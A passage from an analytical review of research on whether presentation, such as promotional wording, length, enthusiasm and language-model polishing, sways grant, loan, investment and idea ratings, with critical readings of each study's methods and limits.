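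Qiu and colleagues suggest that promotional words may reflect how innovative a project is, citing a study by Peng and colleagues that links the two. But Qiu and colleagues' own regression included a novelty score, which had no detectable association with funding. Either the score misses the kind of novelty that reviewers value, or promotional language works for some other reason.

### Longer, harder or clearer

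Studies of other features of grant writing differ on which style succeeds. In *What Words Are Worth*, David Markowitz compared the wording of 19,569 abstracts of projects funded by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) with the size of their awards. Markowitz reports in The Conversation article *Text analysis of thousands of grant abstracts shows that writing style matters* that each additional word was associated with $372 more in funding, up to 681 words, beyond which longer abstracts were associated with less. Abstracts with larger awards also tended to have more words expressing certainty, fewer common words, and a more story-like style with many pronouns.

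A big project may need a longer description. The published abstracts also may not be what the reviewers read. According to APS's *Clearer Grant Titles Can Help Ward Off Funding Critics*, the NSF owns these abstracts, and its programme directors can change them and may ask researchers to help prepare the public version. If someone wrote or expanded an abstract after the award, its length can't have influenced the decision.

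Peter van den Besselaar and Charlie Mom of Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam did include rejected applications in their study, *The effect of writing style on success in grant applications* (2022). They used software to analyse abstracts, project descriptions and CVs, and found that style explained a moderate share of the variation in scores. According to Times Higher Education's *How to write a grant application?* (2022), they studied 2,532 applications from 2014 for the European Research Council's Starting Grants, which pay early-career researchers up to €1.5 million. The article also reports that longer sentences, more jargon and a strong narrative were all associated with higher scores.

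Van den Besselaar and Mom infer that reviewers judge form as well as scientific content, but the correlation could also arise because researchers with more technical plans need more technical terms to describe them. A more informative result is that style predicted success only in the first of the two rounds. Van den Besselaar suggests that the specialists who judge the second round may spend more time on a proposal even when they find it hard to understand. This fits the theories in which careful readers rely less on simple cues. But only a quarter of the applications survive the first round, and if that round favours a certain style, the survivors will be more alike in style. Style would then predict success less well in the second round even if the specialists cared about it just as much.

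The preference for long sentences and jargon does not clearly appear at the NIH. *Toward predicting research proposal success* (2017) analysed 369 applications for R01 grants, a standard NIH research award, and found that clearly articulated proposals were more likely to win. Qiu and colleagues found no clear association between a standard readability score and funding. These results may all be correct for their own funders. The studies may also have measured different things, because a proposal with long sentences can still set out a clear argument, and clear writing often depends on a clear plan.

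### Comparing applicants with themselves

Stronger applicants may write differently, and controls for publications and past grants capture only part of what makes an applicant strong. To address this, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, tested whether the same researcher did better with applications that showed more signs of language model use. They obtained about 1,600 NSF and 4,100 NIH applications, including rejected ones, from two US universities. From the vocabulary of each abstract, they estimated what fraction of its sentences a language model had modified.

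At the NIH, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of estimated language-model use was associated with an increase of about 4 percentage points in the chance of funding. At the NSF, there was no significant association. Qian and colleagues tested whether promotional words drove their estimates of language-model use by removing those words from the analysis, and the estimates hardly changed.

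Comparing applications from the same researcher removes lasting differences in ability, reputation and writing skill, but not differences between projects. Qian and colleagues point out that people may use language models more for projects that are already safer or closer to what the agency wants. Their data give this some support, since applications with more signs of a language model were closer in content to work the agency had recently funded. Rewording alone doesn't explain the resemblance, because when Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite older abstracts, the new versions were no closer to funded work than the originals. The ideas themselves probably differed too, and NIH reviewers may have been rewarding those.

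### Missing rejections and chance findings

Language models have changed how successful applications read. In *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, Naser (2026) counted how often 68 words and phrases that these models tend to overuse appeared in 221,425 abstracts of grants from the NSF, the NIH and the UK's main public research funder. After the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, their frequency rose by 52% at the NSF, 27% at the NIH and 54% in the UK, while sentences and abstracts stayed about the same length. The rate has recently fallen at the NSF and in the UK, but Naser cautions that the decline may be because newer models use fewer of the listed words.

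None of this shows whether the new vocabulary helped anyone get funded, because Naser, Millar and colleagues, and Markowitz all had no rejected applications for comparison. If 40% of successful abstracts contain the word "groundbreaking", the word is associated with success if only 20% of rejected ones contain it, but not if 40% do. Millar and colleagues say that, without rejected applications, their study provides no evidence about whether promotional language sways reviewers. Markowitz could relate wording to the size of an award, but not to the chance of getting one.

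Searching through thousands of phrases creates a different problem, because some will seem to predict funding by chance. If none of Mitra and Gilbert's 20,391 phrases were connected with funding, a test at the 0.001 level would still pick out about 20 of them. Testing predictions on projects left out of the fitting guards against overstating overall accuracy, but it doesn't show that each phrase is a reliable predictor. The top 100 predictors of success include "trash", "lane" and "cats", and the only explanation Mitra and Gilbert could offer for "cats" was that cats are popular on the internet.

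A phrase linked to success only by chance should fail to predict success in new data, so the film study is a useful but imperfect check on Mitra and Gilbert's findings. They found no significant difference in positive or negative sentiment between successful and failed projects, and listed forward-looking phrases such as "will be published" among the signs of success. In the film study, as Lingnan University's *Accelerating Research and Impact* describes it, positive emotion words went with success, while words in the present or future tense went with failure. The researchers explained that these tenses imply uncertainty, but they could just as easily have explained the opposite result by saying that talking about the future conveys confidence.

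## Whether well-presented projects turn out better

Funding records don't show whether people chose well, so researchers have followed loans, start-up companies and research grants for years after the decision. In most cases, projects whose presentation helped them attract money did no better than others, or did worse. The main exception is promotional language in grant applications, which was associated with better results.

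### Loans and start-up companies

Loan repayment is a useful outcome because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. On Prosper, a US site where members of the public lent to strangers, lenders saw each borrower's credit grade, some financial details, and whatever the borrower chose to write about themselves or the loan. Herzenstein, Sonenshein and Dholakia (2011), in *Tell Me a Good Story and I May Lend You Money*, studied 1,493 loan requests from June 2006 and June 2007. Research assistants recorded which of six claims each borrower made: to be trustworthy, successful, hardworking, moral, religious, or in economic hardship.

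Borrowers who made more of these claims attracted more money and paid lower interest rates. Borrowers who called themselves trustworthy received offers averaging 121% of the amount they requested, compared with 82% for the rest. (Lenders could offer more than a borrower requested, and competition between them then lowered the rate.) Among the 728 loans in the sample that lenders funded, 12.2% of borrowers who had made no claims defaulted within two years. The default rate rose with each additional claim, reaching 28.8% for borrowers who made four or more.

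Much of that difference may come from credit grades, because borrowers with worse grades made more claims and lenders could see the grades. After Herzenstein and colleagues controlled for the grade, the loan terms and the borrower's demographics, the remaining links had p-values between about 0.05 and 0.1. The results were also inconsistent. Each additional claim appeared to make borrowers more likely to default than to pay late, and more likely to pay late than on time. It should therefore have made them much more likely to default than to pay on time, but the study found no effect on that comparison. The results were clearer for borrowers who described themselves as successful. They got more money at lower rates, but their claim had no relation to repayment.

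*How accounts shape lending decisions through fostering perceived trustworthiness* describes a similar pattern on a peer-to-peer lending site. Borrowers who combined an explanation with an acknowledgement or a denial were more likely to get a favourable decision, but these accounts predicted worse repayment two years later.

In a 2025 *Journal of Finance* study of start-up pitches, Hu and Ma looked at delivery instead of claims. They collected 1,139 application videos with a median length of 68 seconds. Software rated the founders' facial expressions ten times a second, classified the emotion in their voices, and counted words that standard dictionaries list as positive, negative, warm or related to ability. Hu and Ma then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of these measures that captures the most variation between videos. They call this combination the Pitch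 Factor and interpret it as overall positivity.

In practice, the Pitch Factor mostly measures voice. It has a loading (roughly, a correlation) of 0.91 on how excited the voice sounds and 0.88 on how pleasant it sounds, but only 0.08 on happy faces, 0.06 on warm words and 0.03 on positive words. It does capture something people notice, since online raters who compared two videos for enthusiasm picked the same one as the software 89.5% of the time. But how teams with excited voices fare may be a poor guide to written proposals.

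The accelerators accepted 8.5% of applicants. A team one standard deviation more positive than another had a chance of acceptance 3 percentage points higher, a relative increase of 35%. The most positive fifth of teams had a 12.3% chance and the least positive fifth 6.1%. When Hu and Ma controlled for the founders' education, work experience and gender, the estimate fell only slightly, to 2.6 points. They calculated that unmeasured differences in quality would have to matter between 1.7 and 6.2 times as much as the measured differences to explain the result away, depending on how predictable they assumed funding decisions to be. The lower figure isn't reassuring, because degrees and past jobs reveal little about whether a particular business idea is good.

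Hu and Ma then followed companies that had received early investment by 2017. Those whose pitches were one standard deviation more positive had about 15% fewer employees and were 8.9 percentage points less likely to raise more venture capital and 4.3 points less likely to still have a working website. The venture capital result is the most striking, because founders who are good at persuading one investor should be good at persuading the next. This measure therefore favours enthusiastic teams, yet they still did worse on it.

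These estimates come from only 132 to 174 companies. The accelerators accepted 97 of the 1,139 applicants, so at least 77 of the 174 companies in the survival analysis got their money from other investors, who may never have seen the video. The follow-up was also too short to show which companies became huge successes, and early-stage investors depend on those for much of their profit. If enthusiastic founders take bigger risks, more of their companies could fail while a few do extremely well. Hu and Ma found no sign of this among the top tenth of companies by funding or employment, though they describe those results as noisy.

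Comparing women and men gives another reason to doubt that investors used delivery as evidence. In separate analyses, a one-standard-deviation increase in positivity raised the chance of funding by 17 points for all-women teams and 1.8 points for all-men teams. Investors could be right to weigh delivery so differently only if it were far more informative about women's companies. But when Hu and Ma analysed both groups together, the estimate for women fell to 7.7 points, and the difference from men had a p-value of 0.079.

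### What investors believe about enthusiastic founders

To test whether investors favour enthusiastic teams out of mistaken belief or personal taste, Hu and Ma ran their experiment with 102 Yale management students who had taken a course in entrepreneurial finance. Each student watched ten videos from a pool of 62, decided whether to invest in each company, and estimated its chance of still being in business three years after raising money. They earned course points for choosing companies that had survived or grown fast, and lost points for choosing ones that had failed.

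One standard deviation more positivity made students 12.5 percentage points more likely to invest and raised their estimates of survival by 2 points, from an average of 31%. When Hu and Ma held those estimates constant, positivity still raised the chance of investing by 6.7 points, an effect they attribute to taste.

Hu and Ma conclude that mistaken beliefs account for 82% of the effect and taste for 18%. That sounds as if 82% of the students' extra willingness to invest came from thinking that enthusiastic teams were more likely to survive, but the calculation measures something else. Hu and Ma started with how wrong the students were. Students' estimates of survival rose by 2 points with each standard deviation of positivity, while actual survival among funded companies fell by 11.7 points, which leaves a gap of 13.7 points. Multiplying the gap by the effect of beliefs on investment (2.208)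 gives

$$0.137 \times 2.208 \approx 0.302, \qquad \frac{0.302}{0.302 + 0.067} \approx 82\%$$

Most of the gap comes from what happened to the companies, not from what the students believed. The two parts add up to 37 points, about three times the 12.5-point effect that positivity had on the students' decisions. If the calculation uses only the beliefs that the students stated, it becomes

$$0.020 \times 2.208 \approx 0.044, \qquad \frac{0.044}{0.044 + 0.067} \approx 40\%$$

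These parts add up to 11 points, close to the observed effect. In this version, beliefs account for about 40% of the students' preference for enthusiastic teams, and taste accounts for the other 60%. The 82% comes instead from comparing the students with an ideal investor who knows that enthusiastic teams fail more often and marks them down for it.

The calculation for that ideal investor depends on the figure of 11.7 points, which is shaky because it is based on 495 of the 952 completed viewings, so probably on about 30 companies, all of which somebody had chosen to fund. The share for taste is also uncertain. Hu and Ma point out that if students reported their beliefs imprecisely, some of the effect of beliefs would show up as taste. The same would happen if students expected enthusiastic founders to build larger companies, since the biggest bonus was for companies in the top tenth for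 funding or employment. The calculation holds constant only the students' estimates of survival. The experiment does show that students expected enthusiastic teams to survive more often, but nothing in the follow-up data supports that expectation.

### Papers, journals and further grants

Researchers usually measure how well research projects turn out by counting publications and later grants, since the projects don't default or go bankrupt. Two studies that did this reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether persuasive wording is associated with better work.

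*Is Blinded Review Enough?* (Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray, 2019) examined 6,794 applications from US researchers for $100,000 Gates Foundation grants, mostly for work on infectious disease. Reviewers didn't know who had written the proposals. In an average round, each reviewer read more than 100 proposals and could rate one gold and up to five silver. Kolev and colleagues mainly wanted to know why women still received lower scores, and found that word choice accounted for more than half of the gap.

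Kolev and colleagues distinguished broad words, such as "detection" and "control", which appear about equally often in proposals on every subject, from narrow words, such as "contraceptive", which are common only in proposals on some subjects. Women used more narrow words and fewer broad ones. The researchers used only men's proposals to work out which words went with high scores, then rated every proposal separately on its broad words and its narrow words. A proposal one standard deviation higher on the broad-word rating had about 50% higher odds of a better score from a reviewer. Some of this association is built in, because the rating was designed to fit the scores of men's proposals, which were about two thirds of the total.

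Among 500 funded researchers, those who scored one standard deviation higher on the broad-word rating later published about 12% fewer papers in leading journals and won about 20% fewer NIH grants. But they published about as many papers in total and did no worse when applying for the foundation's second-phase grants. Kolev and colleagues suggest that reviewers are too easily impressed by broad claims.

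Reviewers may also have overlooked a useful sign in how hard the proposals were to read. Kolev and colleagues estimated the school grade a reader would need to follow each proposal. This had no detectable effect on scores, but each additional grade was associated with about 3% more papers in leading journals. Van den Besselaar and Mom found a preference for long sentences and jargon among European reviewers, and the same preference might have helped the foundation choose projects that would produce more of these papers.

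In *Promotional Language and the Adoption of Innovative Ideas in Science* (2024), Peng, Qiu and colleagues report results more favourable to persuasive writing. They studied 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation and about 3,200 to the NIH and NSF. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, the predicted chance of funding rose from 11% for proposals with the least promotional language to 21% for those with the most. Their study shares researchers, two funders and a list of 139 promotional words with the study by Qiu and colleagues, so the two don't confirm each other independently.

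Peng and colleagues also looked at the papers from the funded projects. When promotional words made up 1% of the proposal, the papers appeared in journals with an average impact factor of 6.9. At 2%, the average was 8.6, and the project produced about one more paper. A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its recent articles receive, so it doesn't measure how often these particular papers were cited. Peng and colleagues used it because many of the papers were too new to have been cited much.

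Promotional language may itself affect this outcome. Editors and referees decide what a journal publishes, and they too read text by the researcher who wrote the application. Someone who calls a plan "unprecedented" may describe the results in the same way. If editors respond to that language as grant reviewers seem to, promotional writers will get into better journals even if their research is no better. Actual citations would be a safer measure, but promotion could affect them too, because scientists often choose what to read from titles and abstracts, and a paper in a famous journal starts with more readers. Peng and colleagues leave open whether promotional language helps papers as it seems to help applications.

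Two of the outcomes that Kolev and colleagues used also depend on other people's judgement, since editors choose papers and NIH reviewers choose grants. A bias towards persuasive writers would make their result harder to find, but could by itself produce the result of Peng and colleagues. That bias might not extend to broad words, though. The Gates Foundation deliberately recruited reviewers from many fields, while the NIH sends applications to specialists. Broad wording might please the mixed group and bore the specialists, in which case researchers who use it would get fewer NIH grants even if their ideas were no worse.

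Peng and colleagues also found that proposals with more promotional language tended to be more innovative. They scored each proposal's innovativeness by how unusual its combination of cited work was. Proposals with twice the usual amount of promotional language tended to score 1.4 points higher. Scores typically differ from the median of 8 by about 6 points, so promotional language is a weak sign of innovativeness. As in the study by Qiu and colleagues, the score didn't predict funding, so it doesn't explain why promotional proposals did better.

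To test how promotional words might work on readers, Peng and colleagues replaced them with neutral synonyms, such as "different" for "revolutionary". A language model trained to detect positive tone scored about nine in ten of the NIH and NSF proposals as less positive after every promotional word was replaced. This confirms that promotional words make a proposal's tone more positive, but it doesn't show how they affect grant reviewers.

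### What funded projects leave out

These follow-ups mostly cover only the applicants who got money, which affects the positive and negative results differently. The weaker results of Hu and Ma's more positive teams suggest that investors held them to a lower standard, although a narrower spread of prospects could also explain them. Peng and colleagues instead found that projects with more promotional words did better. If those words had badly fooled reviewers, these projects should have done worse. Their result is therefore evidence that promotional language carries some information, provided that journal placement measures the quality of the work.

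Kolev and colleagues partly avoid the problem by also analysing 1,163 proposals that at least one reviewer had rated gold or silver, including many that the foundation didn't fund. In this larger group, broad wording still predicted fewer NIH grants (about 16% fewer per standard deviation), but it no longer clearly predicted papers in leading journals. Difficult text was still linked to those papers.

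A more basic problem is that the reviewers' average scores didn't predict any of the later outcomes in either group. The proposals that got this far may have been too similar for the scores to separate them, or publications and NIH grants may be the wrong measures. The foundation was looking for unconventional ways to fight disease, and a $100,000 grant probably paid for only a small part of what a laboratory published over the following years. In either case, if the reviewers' overall judgement doesn't predict an outcome, it isn't surprising that one factor in that judgement doesn't predict it either.

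The studies also differ in how much of what they measured was presentation. Promotional words are the closest to pure presentation, because a writer can usually replace them without changing the information. An excited voice may partly reflect a founder's real confidence. Broad and narrow words often describe the project itself, since someone who proposes a new contraceptive can hardly avoid the word "contraceptive". Kolev and colleagues controlled for each proposal's general subject, but if reviewers preferred diagnostic tools to community programmes within a subject, that would still look like a preference for certain words.

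The two grant studies don't really contradict each other, because an applicant can use many promotional words and few broad ones, or the reverse. Nobody has tested both features on the same proposals with the same outcomes. The evidence that presentation misled judges is stronger for Hu and Ma's founders and for borrowers who called themselves successful, because whether a company survives or a loan is repaid doesn't depend on another reader's opinion.

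### After language models made polish cheap

Presentation can stop being informative when it becomes easy to produce. Cong, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Writing Quality and Soft Information in the GenAI Age*, simulated this change using 231,144 Prosper loan requests from 2007 and 2008, before borrowers could have used a language model to write them. They had ChatGPT rewrite the borrowers' descriptions, using instructions like those a borrower might give. People who compared the versions thought the new ones were better written and were more willing to lend based on them.

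Cong and colleagues then trained a model to imitate the lenders' past decisions, using both the financial details and the text, and corrected for repayment being known only for funded loans. When they gave this model the rewritten descriptions, the rate at which it approved loans that would default rose by 8.3 percentage points, more than doubling. The simulated lenders' return on investment fell from 23.9% to 14.5%. To simulate lenders adapting, they retrained the model on data that included rewritten descriptions. The retrained model relied more on financial details, and the return recovered to 20.6%.

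If the simulation is right, the original descriptions contained useful information that the rewriting removed. Cong and colleagues found that the descriptions became more alike, which would make good and bad borrowers harder to tell apart. Spelling, formality and detail used to give lenders clues about a borrower's education and care, whether or not the borrower meant to reveal them. Lenders could benefit from those clues and still be misled by borrowers' claims about themselves, since anyone can type "I am trustworthy". There is evidence that such claims did mislead lenders on the same site at about the same time.

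The size of the loss is less certain, because no real lender judged a rewritten request. The model was trained on descriptions people wrote themselves, so it might make errors on ChatGPT's prose that a person wouldn't. The partial recovery also depends on lenders noticing the change and having other information to rely on, as they did on Prosper with credit grades, debts and payment histories.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025) examines real decisions on Freelancer, a site where employers hire people for individual jobs. AI tools let applicants write polished, tailored cover letters with less effort, and the letters became less informative to employers. The study found no evidence that wages changed or that employers and workers matched more or less often. According to the paper, the consequences could be worse in labour markets where employers have fewer credible alternatives to the cover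 letter.

Stable match rates and wages don't show that employers still choose the right people, because both could stay the same even if employers more often picked the less able of two applicants. Checking this would require an outcome test like those in the lending studies, but one that measures the quality of the finished work instead of repayment.

The older tests also need repeating. The Gates Foundation data end in 2017, the start-up videos in 2019 and the Novo Nordisk applications in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. At that time, promotional wording was associated with papers in better journals, and difficult prose with a stronger publication record. These associations may no longer hold, because applicants mostly had to write that way themselves then and can now ask a language model to do it.

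## Experiments that change the presentation and keep the proposal

Researchers can't fully separate the effect of a proposal's presentation from the effect of its content using records of past decisions, so some researchers rewrite proposals and compare how people judge the versions. The comparison tells us less about presentation if the rewriting also changes what the proposal offers or claims.

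### Padding an idea

Kornish and Jones began with nine collections of real ideas, including 248 for cake frostings, 100 for household products, and several hundred for health apps. In every collection, ideas with longer descriptions tended to get higher creativity ratings. The correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.46 and averaged 0.34. The average correlation between length and purchase intent (how willing raters said they were to buy the product) was only 0.14. Length therefore accounts for about 12% of the variation in creativity ratings and 2% in purchase intent. Each extra word went with a smaller gain as descriptions got longer, but very few descriptions were so long that extra words went with lower ratings.

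More creative ideas might take more words to describe, so Kornish and Jones then varied the length of each idea's description. Their first experiment used 29 student ideas, each in three versions like those of the storage box: the original, a padded one, and one with a few unsurprising details. Each worker rated all 29 ideas but saw only one version of each. The table shows the results of this experiment and three others.

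| Ideas | Change to the description | Raters per version | Effect on creativity rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 student products | Padding, to 1.4–2.3 times the length | 50–52 | +0.10 |
| Same 29 | Unsurprising details, to a similar length | 50–52 | +0.17 |
| Another 29 student products | Repetition, details, uses and options, to 2.0–4.8 times the length | 54–61 | +0.17 |
| Same as previous row | Cut to about 30 characters | 54–61 | −0.59 |
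| 25 health apps | Long versions averaging 2.3 times the short ones | 52–57 | +0.14 per standard deviation of length |
| First 29 again | Padding only | 56 | +0.08 |

The largest effect in the table is the weakest evidence about presentation, because a 30-character description has room for little more than an object's name and main feature. Readers who gave it a low score were judging an idea with most of its content missing. The padded versions provide the cleanest estimates. Their gains of 0.10 and 0.08 points are small compared with the score of about 3.3 for an ordinary description. Padding had no detectable effect on purchase intent, which changed only in the experiment that varied length more drastically.

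Even the padded versions may have changed the content slightly. Six people compared them with the originals and rated the difference in content at 1.83 on average, where 1 means essentially no difference and 2 means a small one. For example, the padded description of the storage box explains that separate compartments will keep fragile items in place, which readers of the original have to work out. Some of the extra credit could therefore come from readers understanding the idea better.

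The health app experiment tested another explanation for why longer descriptions earn higher creativity ratings. Toubia and Netzer had found that ideas seem more creative when they combine closely and loosely associated words in typical proportions, and longer descriptions tend to come closer to those proportions. Kornish and Jones wrote four versions of each app idea so that length and word mix varied independently. Length still raised creativity ratings, while the word mix had no clear effect. They acknowledge that they knew what the experiment was testing when they wrote the versions.

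### Why longer ideas seem more creative

When Kornish and Jones repeated the padding experiment, they also asked raters how complex each idea was and how easy its description was to read. The padded descriptions made ideas seem 0.10 points more complex and were 1.25 points harder to read on a 100-point scale. Kornish and Jones then used mediation analysis, which divides the effect of length on creativity into a part that passes through perceived complexity and a direct part that doesn't. To calculate the first part, they multiplied the effect of length on complexity by the effect of complexity on creativity. In the units of their regression, the result was

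$$\underbrace{0.70}_{\text{total effect}} = \underbrace{0.33}_{\text{direct}} + \underbrace{0.37}_{\text{through complexity}}$$

Slightly more than half of the effect passed through complexity, and the 95% confidence interval for that part (0.07 to 0.73) excludes zero. The same calculation for ease of reading gave 0.015, which is indistinguishable from zero. Reading difficulty seems to contribute by making ideas look more complex, but the evidence for this longer chain is weak: the lower bound of its confidence interval is 0.008.

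Kornish and Jones argue that another explanation is unlikely because the direct part is not statistically significant. That conclusion is too strong, since the estimate is imprecise and 0.33 is nearly as large as 0.37. The analysis also assumes that complexity affects creativity ratings, but a rater might have called an idea complex because they had already decided it was creative. Kornish and Jones accept that mediation analysis can't prove what causes what.

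Reading difficulty may also explain why padding did not increase purchase intent. Raters were less willing to buy products whose descriptions were harder to read, which could cancel out any benefit from making the products sound more useful.

If raters were using length as a shortcut to save effort, the effect should be stronger among people who are hurried or tired. Kornish and Jones looked for this in three ways:

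- They compared the faster and slower halves of the raters. The effect was slightly larger in the faster half, but not significantly so.
- They showed everyone the ideas in the same order and checked whether the effect grew towards the end of the list. It did not.
- They ran another experiment in which people rated either 10 or 30 items. The effect appeared in both groups, with no significant difference between them.

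These tests don't rule out inattention, because the samples may have been too small to detect a difference. Kornish and Jones also excluded anyone who failed an attention check, so the least attentive people were missing. But the results suggest that asking raters to slow down, or giving them fewer ideas, won't remove the effect.

Kornish and Jones think readers assume that a writer has a reason for including each detail. They cite earlier work by Carpenter and colleagues on coffee with "flaked" crystals, a feature that made no real difference. Consumers could reasonably wonder why a company would patent and advertise the flakes if they did nothing. A rater might likewise assume that the extra sentences in the storage box description are there for a reason.

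### Taking length out of the ratings

Extra detail can make an idea stand out only if other ideas have less of it. Kornish and Jones therefore sorted the 248 frosting ideas into eight groups of similar length and had each worker rate just one group. The correlation between length and creativity ratings fell from 0.31 to 0.03.

The new ratings weren't necessarily more accurate. Someone who sees only long descriptions will compare them with one another, so if the longer ideas really are more creative, grouping hides that too. Kornish and Jones say they can't tell from their data which set of ratings is better.

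They also suggest a statistical correction for ratings that an organisation has already collected. It estimates the average relationship between length and creativity, then subtracts the part of each rating that length predicts. In its simplest form,

$$\text{adjusted rating} = \text{rating} - b \times \text{length}$$

where length is the number of standard deviations above or below average and $b$ is the average rise in creativity for each one. For the frosting ideas, $b$ was 0.17, so an idea two standard deviations longer than average would lose 0.34 points. But suppose half of the relationship exists because people with better ideas write more. The idea should then lose only 0.17 points, and the correction penalises it twice as much as it should. Style control in arenas uses the same kind of adjustment.

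Organisations can avoid some of this by setting a minimum and maximum length for contributions. Some ideas need fewer words, but Kornish and Jones think any rough idea has details its author could add.

### Sketches, prototypes and pitches

*Good idea! Or, good presentation?* (2018) examined ratings of 613 ideas that students in a product design class presented over four years as verbal pitches, drawings and prototypes. Reviewers were explicitly told to separate the quality of the idea from the quality of its presentation, but their ratings of the two were still very strongly and positively correlated for every form of presentation and at every stage of the design process. The reviewers may have been unable to separate the two, or students with better ideas may have presented them better.

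Kwon (2019), in *Pitch Perfect*, separated these possibilities by combining three product ideas with three presentations that varied in quality. A moderate idea presented well could come out ahead of excellent ideas presented poorly. It is hard to tell from only three ideas how often this would happen, because that depends on how much the ideas differ in quality. Expertise in product design strengthened the effect of presentation, though Kwon couldn't establish whether experts scored the well-presented ideas higher or lower.

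In *The sketch quality bias*, 400 people rated product ideas with and without sketches, and the quality of the sketch heavily influenced how valuable they thought the idea was. Here too the content may have changed, because a good sketch can show more clearly than a bad one how a product works.

Diefenbach, Hassenzahl and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of concept (re)presentation on users' evaluation and perception*, tested different ways of representing two design concepts on 326 people. The format didn't affect overall evaluations or general impressions of how practical and appealing the products were. This doesn't contradict Kwon's result if all of the formats were competently done, because changing the format is different from changing the quality of the work. Two concepts are also too few to show that format never matters.

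### Enthusiasm that helps and enthusiasm that backfires

Hu and Ma's MBA students favoured enthusiastic founders, but the founders were real, so their enthusiasm might have revealed something about their companies. An earlier experiment by Junchao Li and colleagues used a professional actor instead. According to Tulane University's *Passion pays in crowdfunding, research study shows*, the actor recorded two versions of a pitch, and 120 MBA students watched videos for products from two Kickstarter campaigns. The students reported how enthusiastic they felt, how much they would contribute, and whether they would share the campaign online.

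*Catching Fire and Spreading It* proposes that viewers come to share the speaker's passion, then give money and tell others about the campaign. Li reports that passion strongly predicted funding across this experiment and two studies of real campaigns. The students could learn nothing from the actor's manner about the people behind the product, so any effect it had in the experiment came from presentation. However, the students named an amount without having to pay it.

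A separate study suggests that enthusiasm can go on too long. Lin Jiang, Dezhi Yin and Dong Liu used software to measure joy in presenters' faces in 1,460 Kickstarter pitch videos. According to Georgia Tech's *Finding the 'Goldilocks' Level of Enthusiasm for Business Pitches*, projects did better when the presenter's most joyful moments were more intense, but worse when those moments lasted too long. Morelli (2019), in *Pitching Your Entrepreneurial Idea to get Investors Interested?*, adds that intense joy helped most at the beginning and end of a pitch. The researchers suggest that viewers may see prolonged joy as over-optimism or acting.

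This study observed real campaigns and didn't use an actor or assign anyone to smile for longer. Presenters who smile throughout may have less to say about the product, and funders could be reacting to that. The study also measured facial expressions, whereas Hu and Ma's measure of enthusiasm depended mainly on voices.

Some funders took enthusiasm as an attempt to impress them and became less willing to give, according to a survey and an experiment described in Social Science Space's *The More Enthusiastic, the Better?* (2022). They were more likely to react this way when the entrepreneur seemed to know little about the field. This finding is compatible with the actor experiment, because enthusiasm can still help overall if more people catch it than distrust it.

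### What readers think of AI-edited text

Language models make it easy to polish a text and then test both versions on readers. In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) had a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, edit the abstracts of 150 machine learning papers written before ChatGPT. The model also wrote a new abstract for each paper from the paper's text alone. Then 69 readers, most of whom had written or reviewed machine learning papers, chose among the three versions. They picked the edited abstract 45% of the time and each of the other two 27% to 28% of the time.

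Akpinar and colleagues told about half of the readers how each abstract had been written, and those readers chose the edited one 55% of the time. The other readers showed no significant preference. The two groups made 107 and 98 choices, so the overall figure of 45% implies that the uninformed readers chose the edited abstract about 34% of the time, close to the 33% expected by chance. With 98 choices, the margin of error is at least 9 percentage points either way, so the study could have missed a modest preference for the edited text. But most of the overall preference for the edited abstract seems to reflect what readers think of a human and an AI working together, rather than the polish of the text.

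Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, had GPT-3.5 improve passages from papers on language processing, using prompts that researchers said they used on their own writing. In a pilot study, 20 researchers in the field compared 200 pairs of original and edited passages without knowing which was which, with two people judging each pair. The judges preferred the edited passages for clarity, by 0.38 standard deviations, and for excitement, by 0.26. Their preference was much smaller for authenticity (0.12) and for trustworthiness (0.10, just short of significance).

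The two studies differ in ways that could explain their results. Miletić and Falk asked about clarity directly, while Akpinar and colleagues asked for an overall choice, which might depend more on whether the abstract contained useful results. Miletić and Falk also selected their pairs from the 300 that scored highest for difference in style and meaning. An ordinary edit that changes less would probably have a smaller effect.

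### When polishing changes the claim

Polish may not explain all of either study's results, because the models also changed some of the content. Miletić and Falk note that language models often remove references when they improve a passage. Akpinar and colleagues told their model to follow a publisher's guidelines, which require an abstract to summarise the results and leave out future plans. Following them would mean deleting any plans in the original.

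Models can also change how certain a claim sounds. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a radiology report that lists lung disease as one possible explanation for extra space behind the breastbone. A model's paraphrase presented the disease as the cause. The facts mentioned are nearly the same, but a doctor who relied on the paraphrase might treat a disease the patient doesn't have.

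Belem and colleagues had five language models rewrite 397 scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. Another model then judged whether each rewrite or its original expressed more certainty, without being told which was the original. To check these judgements, the researchers asked 129 people to judge 240 of the pairs. The model's judgements matched the consensus more closely than the average person's did (a rank correlation of 0.47 against 0.34), though people didn't agree very closely with each other.

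When Belem and colleagues asked models only to paraphrase a scientific finding, between 37.5% and 64% of the rewrites changed its certainty, depending on the model. Most models were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to increase certainty as to decrease it. In a test on 500 complete abstracts, increases were 3 to 11 times as common as decreases, though the measure used in this test hasn't been checked as thoroughly against human judgements. One of the models, Llama 3.3, is a larger relative of the model that edited Akpinar's abstracts. It made 12.3% of the claims in abstracts more certain and about 3.5% less certain.

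When an experiment uses a language model to polish a proposal, the model may also strengthen the proposal's claims. If the original says a treatment "may" work and the edited version says it does, a reader who prefers the edited version may be responding to the stronger claim rather than the better writing. The loan requests that Cong and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite may likewise have made stronger claims about the borrower.

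Asking the model to be careful helps only partly. When Belem and colleagues instructed the five models to preserve meaning, invent nothing, and keep the original level of certainty, the share of paraphrased findings whose certainty changed fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases became about equally common, so these prompts would keep a researcher's edited texts from becoming more confident on average. Individual texts would still change, so the researcher would have to compare each rewrite with its original and discard those that make a different claim.

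### Judging applications without the full proposal

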